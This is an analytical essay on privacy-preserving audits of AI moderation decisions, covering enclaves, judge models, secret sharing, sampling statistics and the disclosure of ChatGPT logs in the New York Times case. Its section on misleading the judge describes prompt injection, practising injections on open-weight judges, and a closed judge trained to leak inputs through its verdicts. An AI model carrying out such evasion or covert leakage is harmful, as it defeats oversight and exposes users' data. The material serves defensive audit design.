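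Apple's Private Cloud Compute handles AI requests that are too demanding for a phone or laptop. Apple publishes the server software so outside researchers can inspect it, and Schnabl and colleagues cite this as a precedent for opening their own audit environment to inspection. It is unclear whether Apple also screens requests for policy violations inside these servers.

Meta's Private Processing lets WhatsApp users summarise messages, get writing suggestions and chat with an AI without showing their messages to Meta. Before sending anything, the phone checks that the hashes of the server's software appear in a log kept by the internet company Cloudflare. If Meta ran a special version of the software for one user, that user's phone would refuse to connect unless Meta had logged that version, where others could notice it. The public has to trust Cloudflare not to alter the log, because it isn't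 a Merkle tree.

Meta makes the compiled programs available to "eligible researchers" but keeps the models and system prompts private. An outsider can therefore confirm that two users got the same model but can't test that model. Meta can also withhold a program from researchers, typically for up to 90 days, when an update includes a security fix that its supplier hasn't announced. The program's log entry is there from the start, so a malicious program would leave evidence, but researchers might not examine the program until it had processed three months of messages.

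Frequent updates add to this work. Tetali lists them among the difficulties of private safety systems. Meta releases a new base image for its enclaves every week, so an auditor would have to check about 52 images a year, plus any changes to the classifiers.

Some moderation probably runs inside Meta's enclaves. The software they load includes "integrity models", a database and "thresholds for integrity checks". Meta doesn't define *integrity* in its overview, but social media companies commonly use the word for enforcing their content rules.

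WhatsApp users can also export a report of their interactions with the service, although this feature is off by default. The report contains their messages, the response, the attestation and the hashes of shared components such as the integrity models. This is close to the receipt that an appeal would need, but it lacks a signature over the messages or the response. It also shows the latest available version of each message, which may not be the one that Meta's model read. An auditor can therefore use the report to check which software handled a request, but not whether the quoted text is genuine.

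Pattern Labs and Anthropic's paper describes a reference design, not a deployed service. It recommends letting the parties inspect the enclave's source code, either by sharing it with them privately or by publishing it. It also requires the enclave to handle prompts only as needed for the model to answer. Under that rule, an audit function would need separate agreement from everyone whose data it used.

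OpenAI's Private Inference is the newest of these services. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference*, reports that OpenAI introduced it in September and began a pilot with a small group of business customers on November 25. Prompts and responses stay encrypted except inside isolated hardware, and OpenAI says others can verify the hardware's security. The service is still in alpha, and OpenAI has not given a general release date.

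Two details that matter for auditing remain unclear: whether outsiders will be able to inspect the code and whether the safety classifiers run in the same isolated hardware. 凤凰网's *OpenAI测试“私密推理”* (2026) describes Private Inference and Private Safety Processing as the two components of a single privacy package. OpenAI could therefore run the model in an enclave and the misuse checks on a different system. An attestation for the model's enclave would then not cover the misuse checks.

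| Service or design | Stage in December 2026 | Can outsiders inspect the code? | Does moderation run inside? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple Private Cloud Compute | In production | Yes, the server software | Unclear |
| Meta Private Processing | In production | Eligible researchers can inspect the programs, but not the models or prompts | Probably, at least in part |
| Pattern Labs and Anthropic's design | On paper | The design calls for it | Not specified |
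| OpenAI Private Inference | Pilot | Unclear | Unclear |

### An experiment with enclave-based audits

Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype for cases where the provider won't share its model and the auditor won't share its test questions because the provider might train the model on them. Both parties encrypt their material and send it to the enclave. The enclave runs the test in a sandbox, which keeps either party's code from interfering with the rest of the system. It then publishes a single overall result, with an attestation that identifies the model, the test program and the questions by their hashes.

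The researchers used Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, which run on ordinary processors without a GPU. They tested a compressed version of Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, with 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. They also ran the tests without an enclave, on a similar processor and on a GPU.

| | Enclave | Same number of processor cores, no enclave | GPU, no enclave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
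| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| Accuracy on general-knowledge questions | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |
| Toxic responses | 2.4% | 2.0% | 2.6% |

The enclave cost nearly 50 times as much per token as the GPU, mostly because it ran without one. The enclave itself reduced speed by only about 10%, but it roughly doubled the cost because Amazon's system needs a larger machine, part of which has to stay outside the enclave. Schnabl and colleagues expect GPUs with enclave features to reduce the overhead to as little as five times.

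Re-checking 900 requests of 1,024 tokens each at the prototype's speed would take one machine nearly six days and cost about $53. Re-checking all 10 million decisions in the worked example would cost about $590,000, compared with roughly $12,000 on the unprotected GPU. A classifier that only processes a request and returns a score should be faster, because models process input text faster than they generate new text.

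The compressed model in the enclave was 7.5 percentage points less accurate than the full-precision model on the GPU. The protocol can prove that one model is a compressed version of the other, and Schnabl and colleagues treat an audit of the compressed model as a valid approximation. That may be reasonable for an overall score, but an auditor who wants to know why the system blocked a particular request needs to examine the classifier that blocked it.

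The same compressed model scored 51.4%, 52.6% and 48.6% in three set-ups. The researchers attribute the differences to the random way it picks words. Re-checking a monitor that reasons in words could produce mismatches for the same reason, even if the provider had not cheated, unless the provider had recorded the random values behind each decision.

The experiment tested a model on prepared questions and used no private conversations. Using the method on real moderation decisions would require a way to get authentic records into the enclave and a reference label for each one. The next section covers whether a model inside the enclave could supply those labels.

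### What can someone with access to the machine do?

In autumn 2025, academic researchers published three attacks on enclave hardware, Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail. Between them, the attacks could expose protected data on server chips from Intel and AMD. The attackers needed physical access to the machine, but their equipment cost $1,000 or less. WireTap and TEE.fail also recovered the secret keys that chips use to sign attestation reports, so the researchers could forge reports that passed the normal checks. TEE.fail also undermined Nvidia's GPU protection, because it relies on the main processor's enclave.

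Intel and AMD replied that their enclaves are not designed to protect against physical attacks of this kind. That leaves the company running the machines responsible for physical security. Guarded data centres may be enough for a customer worried about hackers on the internet, but an auditor is in a weaker position because the company that controls the building may be the provider under audit or its business partner. A dishonest provider with a stolen signing key could run any classifier and produce attestations for the approved one.

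Meta's current overview covers physical attacks. Meta encrypts the enclave's main memory and restricts access to its data centres, and the outside relay makes it hard to route a particular user to a compromised machine. Meta also records its authorised machines in a log that researchers can inspect. This should help against a key stolen from a chip elsewhere, since that chip would not be in the log.

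These measures offer less protection against Meta itself, which decides which machines to authorise. Meta writes that defeating its attestation "would require collusion with our hardware vendors", so it leaves this threat out of its analysis. TEE.fail suggests that an insider with access to an authorised machine might be able to defeat it without the vendor's help.

The original moderation decision has to happen where the provider serves its model, but an auditor can re-check the stored decision elsewhere, such as in a data centre with no ties to the provider. The provider then can't tamper with the hardware. The data centre's operator could still attack the machine to read the prompts, so customers would have to trust that operator instead.

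The auditor could also repeat the check on chips from different manufacturers. Schnabl and colleagues point out that this makes the result more trustworthy but the data less safe, because an attacker has to break every system to fake a consistent result but only one to steal the inputs. If each of two systems has an independent 10% chance of being broken, the chance that an attacker can fake both results is 1%, but the chance that the inputs leak is 19%. An auditor who cares most about privacy should use one enclave and send it as few records as possible.

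## Can a model in the enclave replace the human reviewer?

Rerunning the provider's classifier in an enclave can confirm that it produced a decision, but not that the decision was correct. Checking correctness requires a reference label, and if no person may read the input, a model inside the enclave has to supply it. In tests published in 2026, models applied simple rules about as consistently as people do. But they still make too many mistakes for an auditor to use their labels without correction, especially when looking for inputs that were wrongly allowed.

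### A model as the trusted third party

*Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference for Problems Currently Infeasible* (Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues, 2025) proposes that parties who distrust each other could give their secrets to a model they all trust, an arrangement the paper calls a *Trusted Capable Model Environment*. The parties agree on the model, its instructions, the inputs it accepts and the answers it may give. In one example, a regulator wants to know whether a company handles personal data safely. The model reads the company's code and database, and the regulator receives only YES or NO.

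To replace the human reviewer, the model must keep nothing from one case to the next. The paths by which information enters and leaves must be fixed in advance, and the parties must be able to check them. An enclave helps with both conditions, but current GPUs don't guarantee that data from one case is erased before the next, so operators may have to switch the GPUs off between cases. The model must also be good enough at the task, which attestation can't show.

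Unlike a zero-knowledge proof, such a model can apply the parts of a policy that nobody can write as a formula, but the parties give up mathematical certainty that the answer is correct. Models can also fail at exact tasks. When Shumailov and colleagues asked Gemini 1.5 Flash to check whether graphs were correctly coloured, it was right only 35% of the time. An audit should therefore leave exact steps, such as comparing hashes, to ordinary code.

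Duddu and He (2026), in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, ran a model inside an enclave and found that it can still leak its inputs through its answers. They trained the model to avoid repeating sensitive text and added a monitor that rewrites suspicious outputs. A moderation audit can use a simpler defence and restrict the judge model's output to a few fixed words, since it needs no others to give its verdict.

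### The auditor in a box

*Auditor in a box*, a 2026 post with open-source code, implements the proposal as a working prototype. Both parties sign a *plan*, which lists the inputs, every processing step and the outputs. Each step is either a short program or a call to a named open-weight model with written instructions. The provider encrypts its conversation logs so that only the enclave can open them. When the provider submits a question, the enclave checks that the plan permits it, runs it and releases only the agreed output.

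The prototype's main purpose is to let a provider look for misuse while the customer verifies that the provider looks for nothing else. *Enabling Verifiably-Scoped Monitoring through Large Language Models and Trusted Compute* presents the same kind of protocol as a way to reconcile monitoring with zero data retention (ZDR). The provider still holds encrypted logs, so the post calls its version "ZDR-lite".

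An auditor could adapt the design to judge moderation decisions. Suppose a hospital pharmacist asks how to dose botulism antitoxin, and the provider's biology classifier blocks the request. The policy forbids help with making toxins but permits questions about treating patients. The dispute could go as follows:

1. Before any dispute, the provider, the hospital and the auditor sign a plan. It names the judge model and the policy version, and it permits three answers: "permitted", "forbidden" and "uncertain".
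2. When the classifier blocks the request, the provider's software encrypts the full input for the enclave. It also gives the hospital a signed receipt containing a commitment to the input.
3. The hospital disputes the denial. The enclave decrypts the record and checks it against the commitment.
4. The judge reads the policy and the input, but not the classifier's verdict.
5. An ordinary program discards any output other than the three agreed words.
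6. The judge wrongly answers "forbidden" because the request mentions a toxin and a quantity. The hospital appeals and proposes a narrower question: "Does the user ask only about treating a patient?" The other parties sign it, the enclave runs it, and the answer is yes.
7. The auditor counts a wrong denial. A public ledger records the signatures, verdicts and appeal, with a summary of a few words but none of the conversation.

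The prototype also lets a party appeal by making a small correction to the data and showing that the flag disappears. In a moderation audit, the corrected text would no longer be what the user sent, so the auditor shouldn't use it to judge the decision, though it could help explain what triggered the classifier. Rejected appeals stay in the ledger, so others can see when someone keeps trying small changes until one works.

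According to the post, this process can resolve "basically any dispute", because a wrongly flagged party will have evidence that clears it. That seems too optimistic for moderation. Where a policy permits either decision, as Anthropic's does for low-risk dual use, no evidence can settle the case. Like other appeals, the process would also rarely bring up inputs that were wrongly allowed.

The prototype runs its example plans in a real enclave, but it isn't ready for private data. Anyone can sign in to the demonstration as both parties, a restart may erase the data, and no determined attacker has tested it. Its worked example calculates the share of a user's chats that are about work, which is much easier than judging a moderation decision.

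### How well do models apply a written policy?

*Are Open-Weight LLMs Ready for Social Media Moderation?* (2026) compared models with human moderators on posts from the social network Bluesky. The models agreed with Bluesky's moderation service on whether a post was rude 84% to 91% of the time, while human moderators agreed with each other 83% to 92% of the time. *Iris Content Guard* (Ovalle, Proud and colleagues, 2026) found that a jury of models matched the majority view of three people on 88% of requests to AI assistants and 83% of responses. Pinterest has used model labels daily for over a year to estimate how often its users see forbidden content. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) reports that this costs less than a tenth as much as human review, with decisions of comparable quality.

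Results are worse when violations are rare. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) tested several models on 4,000 Bluesky posts they had labelled themselves. Gemma 4 31B, the judge in the prototype's example plan, had 87% precision and 97% recall on posts that Bluesky had already moderated, but only 42% precision and 67% recall on 1,000 random posts. The best model, Gemini 3.5, had only 55% precision on the random posts. The random-post figures are rough because only 27 of those posts broke the rules.

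Gemma's results imply that it wrongly flagged about 2.6% of harmless posts. If a judge with the same error rates reviewed the 9.97 million allowed requests in the worked example, it would find about 670 of the 1,000 that were wrongly allowed. It would also flag about 256,000 harmless requests.

Giving the models detailed rules, rather than only a description of each category, roughly halved the share of posts they flagged and improved F1 by up to 25%. The plan should therefore include the full guidelines that human reviewers use.

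Exceptions make policies harder to apply. *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could list exactly which rules each of 1,000 conversations broke. The policies averaged 16 rules at the easiest level and 33 at the hardest. The table shows how often the models' lists were exactly right.

| Model and method | Independent rules | Rules with exceptions and conditions | The same in an invented framework |
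|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, whole policy at once | 54.0% | 35.3% | 12.9% |
| GPT-5.5, one rule at a time | 47.8% | 51.5% | 12.1% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, whole policy at once | 38.6% | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, one rule at a time | 46.5% | 42.3% | 8.0% |

An exact list is harder to produce than a verdict of "permitted" or "forbidden", so the models would judge a denial better than these scores indicate. The scores still suggest that a plan should break a complicated policy into separate questions, particularly for a smaller judge. A common mistake was matching keywords and missing the context, such as treating a claim the chatbot had rejected as one it had made.

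OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports that the larger of these two open-weight models classified 46.3% of test cases correctly under every policy supplied, compared with 52.2% for OpenAI's unreleased internal model. OpenAI warns that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can do better.

Ovalle and colleagues compared these models with newer ones. Their own classifier, Iris Content Guard, scored highest:

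| Model | Applies a policy supplied by the user? | F1 on requests | F1 on responses | Safe requests wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | Yes | 74.7% | 64.7% | 5.1% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | Yes | 76.5% | 67.9% | 4.8% |
| Shieldstral-1.0-3B | Yes | 73.5% | 71.0% | 17.4% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Yes | 86.1% | 78.6% | 7.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | Yes | 88.5% | 80.3% | 8.6% |
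| Iris Content Guard | No | 88.8% | 89.0% | 11.6% |

Iris learned one 14-category policy in training, so it can't judge decisions made under a different provider policy. A general-purpose open model such as DeepSeek's looks more suitable. Nearly half of the test requests were harmful, so every model's F1 would be much lower on ordinary traffic. Three other models labeled the responses, so the scores on responses partly measure agreement with those models.

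*It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (2026) objects to the whole approach. It argues that moderation also requires deliberation, appeals and an understanding of the community's values, and that AI can "only look backward". The objection is strongest for new or ambiguous cases, where a model could settle an open policy question without anyone noticing. The "uncertain" answer helps only if the judge gives it in those cases and the auditor reports how often it does.

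### Errors that the judge and the classifier share

A judge is least useful if it makes the same mistakes as the classifier. In the worked example, the classifier misses 1,000 of 10,000 forbidden requests. Suppose the judge also misses 10% of forbidden requests. If its mistakes are independent of the classifier's, it will find 900 of the 1,000 wrong allowances. If it misses 600 of those 1,000, it will find only 400, and the auditor will put the classifier's recall at about 96% when it is really 90%. Disguised requests could easily cause this, since a disguise that gets past one model may get past another.

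Adding judges helps less than their number suggests. If *k* judges' errors have an average correlation of ρ, they provide as much evidence as

k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent judges. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured a correlation of 0.391 among nine models on a task other than moderation, which makes them worth 2.18 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of about 1,000 items, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. At that correlation, even 100 judges would be worth only about 2.5.

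*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten open-weight judges provided as much evidence as 3.51 independent ones. Using different model families, prompts or training seeds did not eliminate the errors they shared. An auditor should therefore not treat a unanimous verdict as proof, and should test the judges on human-labelled cases that the classifier got wrong.

### Inputs written to mislead the judge

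A user can write instructions in a request to get the judge to call it harmless. This is a form of *prompt injection*, in which a model follows instructions in material it should only examine. OpenAI tested whether user text could make its models output "access granted" against their instructions. The attempts failed about 73% of the time against the larger gpt-oss-safeguard model and about 51% of the time against the smaller one. OpenAI tested the models as chatbots, so the rates may differ when they classify text.

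Because the judge's weights are public, an attacker can test injections on a private copy until one works. A provider could also run the judge on its own traffic and adjust its classifier to match the judge's decisions, even where the judge misapplies the policy.

*Auditor in a box* suggests choosing the judge at random from several approved models when the audit runs. An injection that fools one of five models would have a 20% chance of success. With a majority vote among all five, it would have to fool three. Each party could also add a secret filter to detect injections, which the other party couldn't test injections against beforehand. The enclave would have to restrict what the filters release, because they are unaudited programs that read private data. A provider could also use its filter to exclude embarrassing cases by labeling them attacks, so the auditor should count the exclusions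 and let users appeal them.

A closed model would be harder to practice fooling, but the parties couldn't inspect it. Its developer could train it to leak other information from the inputs by encoding it in wrong verdicts.

In *Agentic Witnessing*, Rowstron (2026) describes a system for auditing private software in which a model in an enclave reads the files and answers true-or-false questions about them. Rowstron accepts that the owner can hide instructions to the model in the files, since the model has to read them. The system keeps a signed record of everything the model read, which could expose the attempt in a later dispute. The record could deter a company with a reputation to protect, but probably not an anonymous user who is already trying to misuse the model.

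Rowstron's system can also send material to a stronger model outside the enclave. In a moderation audit, that would show users' inputs to another AI company.

### Checking the judge against people

People can correct the judge's errors by labelling a small random sample of the cases it judged:

estimated share = judge's share + average of (human label − judge's label)

A label is 1 if the denial was right and 0 if it was wrong. Suppose the judge labels all 30,000 denials in the worked example, 36% of them as right. People then read 500 of the denials and disagree with the judge on 60, or 12%, which is the disagreement rate that Ovalle and colleagues found for requests. The judge had labeled 45 of those 60 denials as right and the other 15 as wrong. The average difference between the human label and the judge's label is therefore (15 − 45)/500, or −6 percentage points, so the corrected estimate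 is 30%.

This estimate has a margin of error of about three percentage points. Without the judge, people would have to read about 900 denials to get the same precision, so the judge saves nearly half of the reading but doesn't replace the reviewers. Dobi and colleagues recommend drawing the checked cases from the same random sample as the measurement, because a hand-picked test set can give misleading error rates for the judge.

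The judge saves more work on wrong allowances. At Gemma's error rates, a reviewer who read 3,000 requests it flagged would find about eight wrong allowances, while one who read 3,000 chosen at random would probably find none. But the 330 wrong allowances the judge missed would be nearly impossible to find, and they may include the best-disguised attacks. Judging every allowed request also takes time. In Majumdar and colleagues' tests, Gemma processed about 49 posts a minute with the full policy. At that rate, one installation would need about 141 days to judge a month's requests.

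Someone must still be allowed to read the calibration sample. A hospital could have its own cleared staff label its cases, but the auditor would then have to trust a party to the dispute.

### How much can yes-or-no answers reveal?

If the output filter lets through only "yes" or "no", each run releases at most one bit, even if an attacker takes over the judge. But the attacker could ask whether the first bit of the message is 1, then the second, and so on. Over 10,000 runs, this could release 10,000 bits, or 1,250 characters of ordinary text, which is enough to reproduce many prompts in full.

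With *K* questions and *A* possible answers to each, the most that the answers can reveal is

K × log₂(A) bits

Rowstron's system permits four answers ("true", "false", "unsure" and "error"), with a suggested limit of 40 questions per session. A session can therefore reveal at most 80 bits through its answers, or about ten characters. Each new session allows another 80 bits, so the data's owner also has to limit the number of sessions. Response times could leak more information, which the system could prevent by making every answer take the same time.

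The number of bits doesn't measure how sensitive they are. A single "yes" could reveal that a particular patient asked about HIV, and 20 yes-or-no answers are enough to single out one customer among a million. The plan therefore has to restrict which questions the auditor may ask as well as how many. The limit should apply to each record separately, because 10,000 different questions about one record could reveal all of it, while asking whether the decision was right for 10,000 different records reveals one verdict about each.

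An enclave may lose its count when it restarts, so the parties should keep the count outside it, for example in the public ledger, and the enclave should not run without the latest entry.

### Minimum group sizes and added noise

An auditor who needs only an error rate can ask for totals instead of individual verdicts. The prototype's example plan sets a minimum group size of three conversations. This doesn't protect anyone if all three have the same result, because the total then reveals each conversation's result. The minimum also doesn't stop an auditor from requesting totals for two large groups that differ by one conversation and subtracting them to get that conversation's result.

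Random noise can prevent this subtraction. In *differential privacy*, the program adds a random amount to each total, so that including or excluding any one case barely changes the probability of any published result. A standard method for counts is

published count = true count + Laplace(1/ε)

The Laplace distribution produces mostly small positive and negative numbers. A smaller ε means more noise and more privacy. With ε = 0.5, including or excluding one case can make any result at most 1.65 times as likely, and the noise stays within six cases 95% of the time. Six cases are less than one percentage point of a sample of 900 denials, much smaller than the sampling error, but noise of that size would make the count useless for a clinic with only 12 denials.

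Privacy loss adds up across totals. If the auditor wants 20 totals from the same 900 cases and the parties keep the overall ε at 0.5, each total gets an ε of 0.025. The noise can then reach 120 cases, or 13 percentage points. The guarantee also covers one case at a time, so a user with 50 conversations in the sample gets much weaker protection unless the parties add more noise. An auditor should therefore choose a few important totals before the audit begins.

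## Can a random sample of inputs be disclosed safely?

Even an audit that relies on a judge model needs people to read a few hundred cases. Escrow could let them read those cases and no others. The provider encrypts each record when it makes the decision, several independent organisations share control of the key, and those organisations decrypt a random sample that nobody could have predicted.

### A protocol for opening a sample

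The full procedure could work as follows:

1. The provider's software encrypts the input, the decision, and the classifier and policy versions, using a separate key for each record. It publishes a commitment to the record and gives the user a receipt.
2. The software then encrypts each record's key so that any three of five key-holders can recover it together. The holders might include the auditor, a university and a civil liberties group, but not the provider.
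3. At the end of the month, the provider publishes the Merkle root of its log. After that, it can't change an entry without detection.
4. A public source produces a random number, and a published program turns it into a list of cases.
5. Three holders check the list and open only those records.
6. A program compares each opened record with its commitment. A missing or mismatched record counts as a failure, and nobody may replace it with another.
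7. Reviewers label the cases in a controlled room, on computers with no internet connection.
8. The auditor publishes totals and deletes the opened copies. The holders destroy their keys for that month, so that nobody can read the unopened records.

The usual way to split a key is *secret sharing*. Suppose the key is 42 and any two of three holders should be able to recover it. The software picks a random line that equals 42 at x = 0, such as y = 42 + 5x, and gives each holder one of the values at x = 1, 2 and 3, which are 47, 52 and 57. Two holders can combine their points to find the line and read off the key. One holder can't, because a line through a single point can have any value at x = 0. Adding a squared term to the equation makes three holders necessary. Real systems use very large numbers and arithmetic that wraps around.

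If the holders put the key back together, whoever ran that computer could copy it and open every record. *Threshold decryption* avoids this. The software hides each record's key behind a value B⁴², where B is a random number stored with that record. The first holder returns B⁴⁷ and the second returns B⁵². Since 2 × 47 − 52 = 42, anyone can compute

B⁴² = (B⁴⁷)² / B⁵²

and open that record. In a suitable mathematical group, nobody can feasibly work out the exponents from these values, so the secret stays hidden and the other records stay closed.

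Most of these parts already work in other settings. In Colorado's election audits, counties upload their ballot records before officials roll ten-sided dice in public to choose which ballots to check. Browsers rely on public Merkle-tree logs of website certificates. Several organisations jointly run the drand network, which uses threshold cryptography to publish a new random number every few seconds. OpenAI writes encrypted records to storage that its customers control. But no AI provider appears to have combined these parts to audit moderation decisions, and giving the keys to a group of outside holders is still a proposal.

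### Why the provider must fix the log first

If a provider knew which 900 denials the auditor would open, it could replace the records of wrong denials with ones that show correct denials. In the worked example, about 630 of the 900 would be wrong, and the auditor would report a precision of 100% instead of 30%. Doing this for all 30,000 denials would take far more work, and the provider would have to do it before it published the commitments.

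The random number must also come from outside the log. If the program chose cases using only the log's Merkle root, the provider could change an unimportant detail, such as a timestamp, and get a different sample. It could repeat this until the sample contained nothing the provider wanted to hide.

If a fraction *f* of the records is altered, the chance that a random sample of *n* contains at least one of them is

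1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If 0.1% of records have been altered, opening a random sample of 3,000 gives a 95% chance of finding at least one of them. A provider that could keep redrawing the sample would need about 20 attempts, on average, to get one with no altered records.

| Altered records in 10 million | 900 opened | 3,000 opened | 30,000 opened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 (1%) | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
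| 10,000 (0.1%) | 59% | 95% | over 99.9% |
| 1,000 (0.01%) | 9% | 26% | 95% |
| 100 (0.001%) | 1% | 3% | 26% |

The formula assumes that the auditor recognises an altered record on opening it. The auditor can use the commitment to detect any change made after the decision, but would need the user's own copy or receipt to detect a record that the provider falsified before committing to it. If one user in ten kept a receipt, an auditor who opened 3,000 records could check only about 300 of them this way, and the chance of detection would fall from 95% to 26%.

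### How many people lose some privacy?

The privacy cost depends mostly on which error the auditor is looking for. These are the sample sizes derived earlier, applied to the same month of 10 million requests:

| Purpose | Records opened | Share of the group | Do people have to read them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect alteration of 0.1% of records | 3,000 of all records | 0.03% | No, a program can compare them |
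| Estimate precision to within 3 points | 900 denials | 3% | Yes |
| Find at least one wrong allowance | 30,000 allowed requests | 0.3% | Yes |
| Estimate wrong allowances to within 50% | 150,000 allowed requests | 1.5% | Yes |

Most of the people affected did nothing wrong, since the policy permitted most of the denied requests and nearly all of the allowed ones.

If reviewers read 0.3% of allowed requests, someone with 100 allowed requests a month would have a 26% chance of having at least one read. If the audit ran every month, the chance over a year would be 97%. An auditor could therefore check denials every month and take the large sample of allowed requests less often.

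Reviewers may also see far more than one message per case, because a record can include attached files and earlier requests.

### The order to produce 20 million conversations

The largest known disclosure of AI conversations came from a copyright case. The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023, alleging that the company had copied millions of its articles. National Law Review (2026) says the consolidated proceedings combine 16 lawsuits by news organisations and authors. The news organisations wanted ChatGPT's logs to see whether it had reproduced their articles, not to check whether its moderation decisions were right.

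The parties argued for months about how many conversations OpenAI should hand over. According to OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit*, the Times began by demanding 1.4 billion in May 2025. In a later motion, the news organisations (News Plaintiffs, 2026) write that they asked for a sample of 120 million and accepted OpenAI's proposal of 20 million as a first step. OpenAI then wanted to search the sample itself and hand over only the conversations that involved the plaintiffs' work. In November 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered it to produce all 20 million after removing identifying details.

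OpenAI objected that nearly all the conversations were irrelevant. In a letter to the court, OpenAI (2025) pointed out that the plaintiffs and their expert had put the share with relevant outputs at 0.001% to 0.006%, which would be 200 to 1,200 conversations. It added that the plaintiffs had objected to a request for 82,150 logs from their own side as disproportionate. In December, OpenAI (2025) argued that the scale of the disclosure violated the federal rule requiring proportionate evidence-gathering. The News Plaintiffs (2025) called the privacy concern "simply a pretext" for withholding evidence. According to OpenAI, the plaintiffs and the judge relied on Anthropic's willingness to produce five million conversations in another case.

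At the plaintiffs' estimated rates, a sample of 50,000 to 300,000 conversations would probably have contained at least one relevant conversation, but one example would not have shown how often ChatGPT reproduced articles. Even at the lowest rate, 20 million conversations should contain about 200 relevant ones, enough to estimate the rate to within about 14%. The plaintiffs therefore had a statistical reason to want a large sample, but that doesn't mean they needed to read the irrelevant conversations in it.

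Wang accepted that the privacy concerns were sincere but refused to reconsider. On January 5, 2026, District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the orders as "neither clearly erroneous nor contrary to law", according to the ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*. OpenAI had relied on a wiretap case, but Stein considered ChatGPT users' privacy interest weaker because they had voluntarily given their conversations to OpenAI. He also noted that OpenAI had cited no case requiring a court to choose the least burdensome way of gathering evidence.

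The users had three main protections: the plaintiffs received a sample rather than the whole archive, OpenAI removed identifying details, and access controls limited copying and printing. Nobody asked the users for consent, and Techdirt's *Judge Orders OpenAI To Give Lawyers 20 Million Private Chats* (2025) objected that they weren't notified either. The article refers to 20 million users, but there were probably fewer, since one person can have many conversations.

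OpenAI delivered the sample on December 15, 2025, while its appeal was pending. An AI tool had made more than 19 billion redactions, which the judge estimated at over a thousand per conversation. Wang called the result "unusable". OpenAI produced a version with fewer redactions on January 22, a week before evidence gathering ended. The plaintiffs say this version still hid some of their names and web domains, which they needed for their searches.

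The court later ordered a much larger disclosure. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reported in March that Wang had told OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs from before the company introduced a filter to stop ChatGPT from reproducing protected books and articles.

In July, the plaintiffs asked the court to punish OpenAI, alleging that it had kept deleting conversations, including some already chosen for the sample, despite an order to preserve them. By their account, OpenAI replaced over a million of the chosen conversations because of deletions and another 731,402 because of a "processing error". In their motion, they also put the total at over two million, though these two figures seem to add up to less. They said the replacements made the sample less representative, with too few conversations in which ChatGPT had looked up articles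 online.

OpenAI rejected these accusations and called the motion an "end run around proving their case", according to MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets’ sanctions motion seeks to ‘rewrite history’* (2026). Rijo's *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (2026) reports that on November 2 the parties were still waiting for a ruling on whether the main claims could be decided without a trial.

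A moderation audit should forbid replacing missing records with new ones. Suppose 45 of the 900 selected denials are missing, and 257 of the remaining 855 were correct. Precision could be anywhere from 29% to 34%, depending on how many of the missing denials were correct. The auditor should publish that range and report the missing records as a record-keeping failure.

An auditor given these 20 million logs would also have struggled to interpret the moderation decisions in them. According to the plaintiffs' motion, OpenAI wrote in March 2025 that it had no documentation explaining every field in the logs, and none about classifiers.

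The dispute also suggests that the provider should not run the review room. The plaintiffs' lawyers and experts had to inspect OpenAI's training data on OpenAI's laptops in a single room in San Francisco. They reported nearly a dozen disruptions in the first week and said OpenAI's engineers later erased their programs and search results from one machine. OpenAI replied that a change the plaintiffs had requested wiped the folder structure on a temporary drive, and that the plaintiffs only had to repeat their searches. An independent operator would have had less reason to obstruct the work, and fewer people would have suspected it of doing so.

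### Redaction, consent and notice

Redaction must remove what identifies people while leaving what reviewers need for the audit. In the earlier pharmacist example, reviewers don't need the hospital's name, but they do need to know that a hospital pharmacist asked about treating a patient, because that can change which decision is correct.

Redaction also interferes with the check for altered records, since a redacted text no longer matches a commitment to the original. The provider could solve this by committing to each sentence separately and joining the commitments in a Merkle tree. Reviewers would then see most sentences, with commitments in place of the hidden ones. Someone independent should decide what to hide, because the provider could hide the words that show its mistake.

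Asking the selected users for consent respects their wishes but can bias the sample. Suppose the auditor selects 900 denials, of which 30% were right, and 60% of the wrongly denied users agree but only 20% of the rightly denied users do. The reviewers would read 378 wrong denials and 54 right ones, so the precision would appear to be 12.5% instead of 30%. Consent at sign-up would avoid this bias, because users would agree before anyone knew which requests the auditor would select. But it gives users little choice if they can't use the service without agreeing.

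Notifying people that their records were sampled doesn't bias the sample if they can't withdraw those records. It lets them complain and find out what reviewers saw. The provider might not know whom to notify, though, because the user may be a customer of another company that calls the model over the API. Notification could also alert someone under investigation for serious misuse, so the auditor would have to delay it in those cases.

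Redaction by an independent party and notice after the review seem the best compromise for the first sample of denials. Consent suits a separate collection of example cases that the auditor won't use to estimate an error rate.

### Can someone identify the writer of a redacted chat?

AI models have made redaction less reliable because they can combine many small clues. *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (2026) tested how much Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an open-weight model, could infer from sanitised logs. The model's F1 scores were 0.86 for the user's country, 0.76 for gender and 0.51 for age bracket. Its answers for country and gender were stable after the first 5% of a user's history. However, it mistook half of the women for men and placed nobody over 45 in the correct age bracket.

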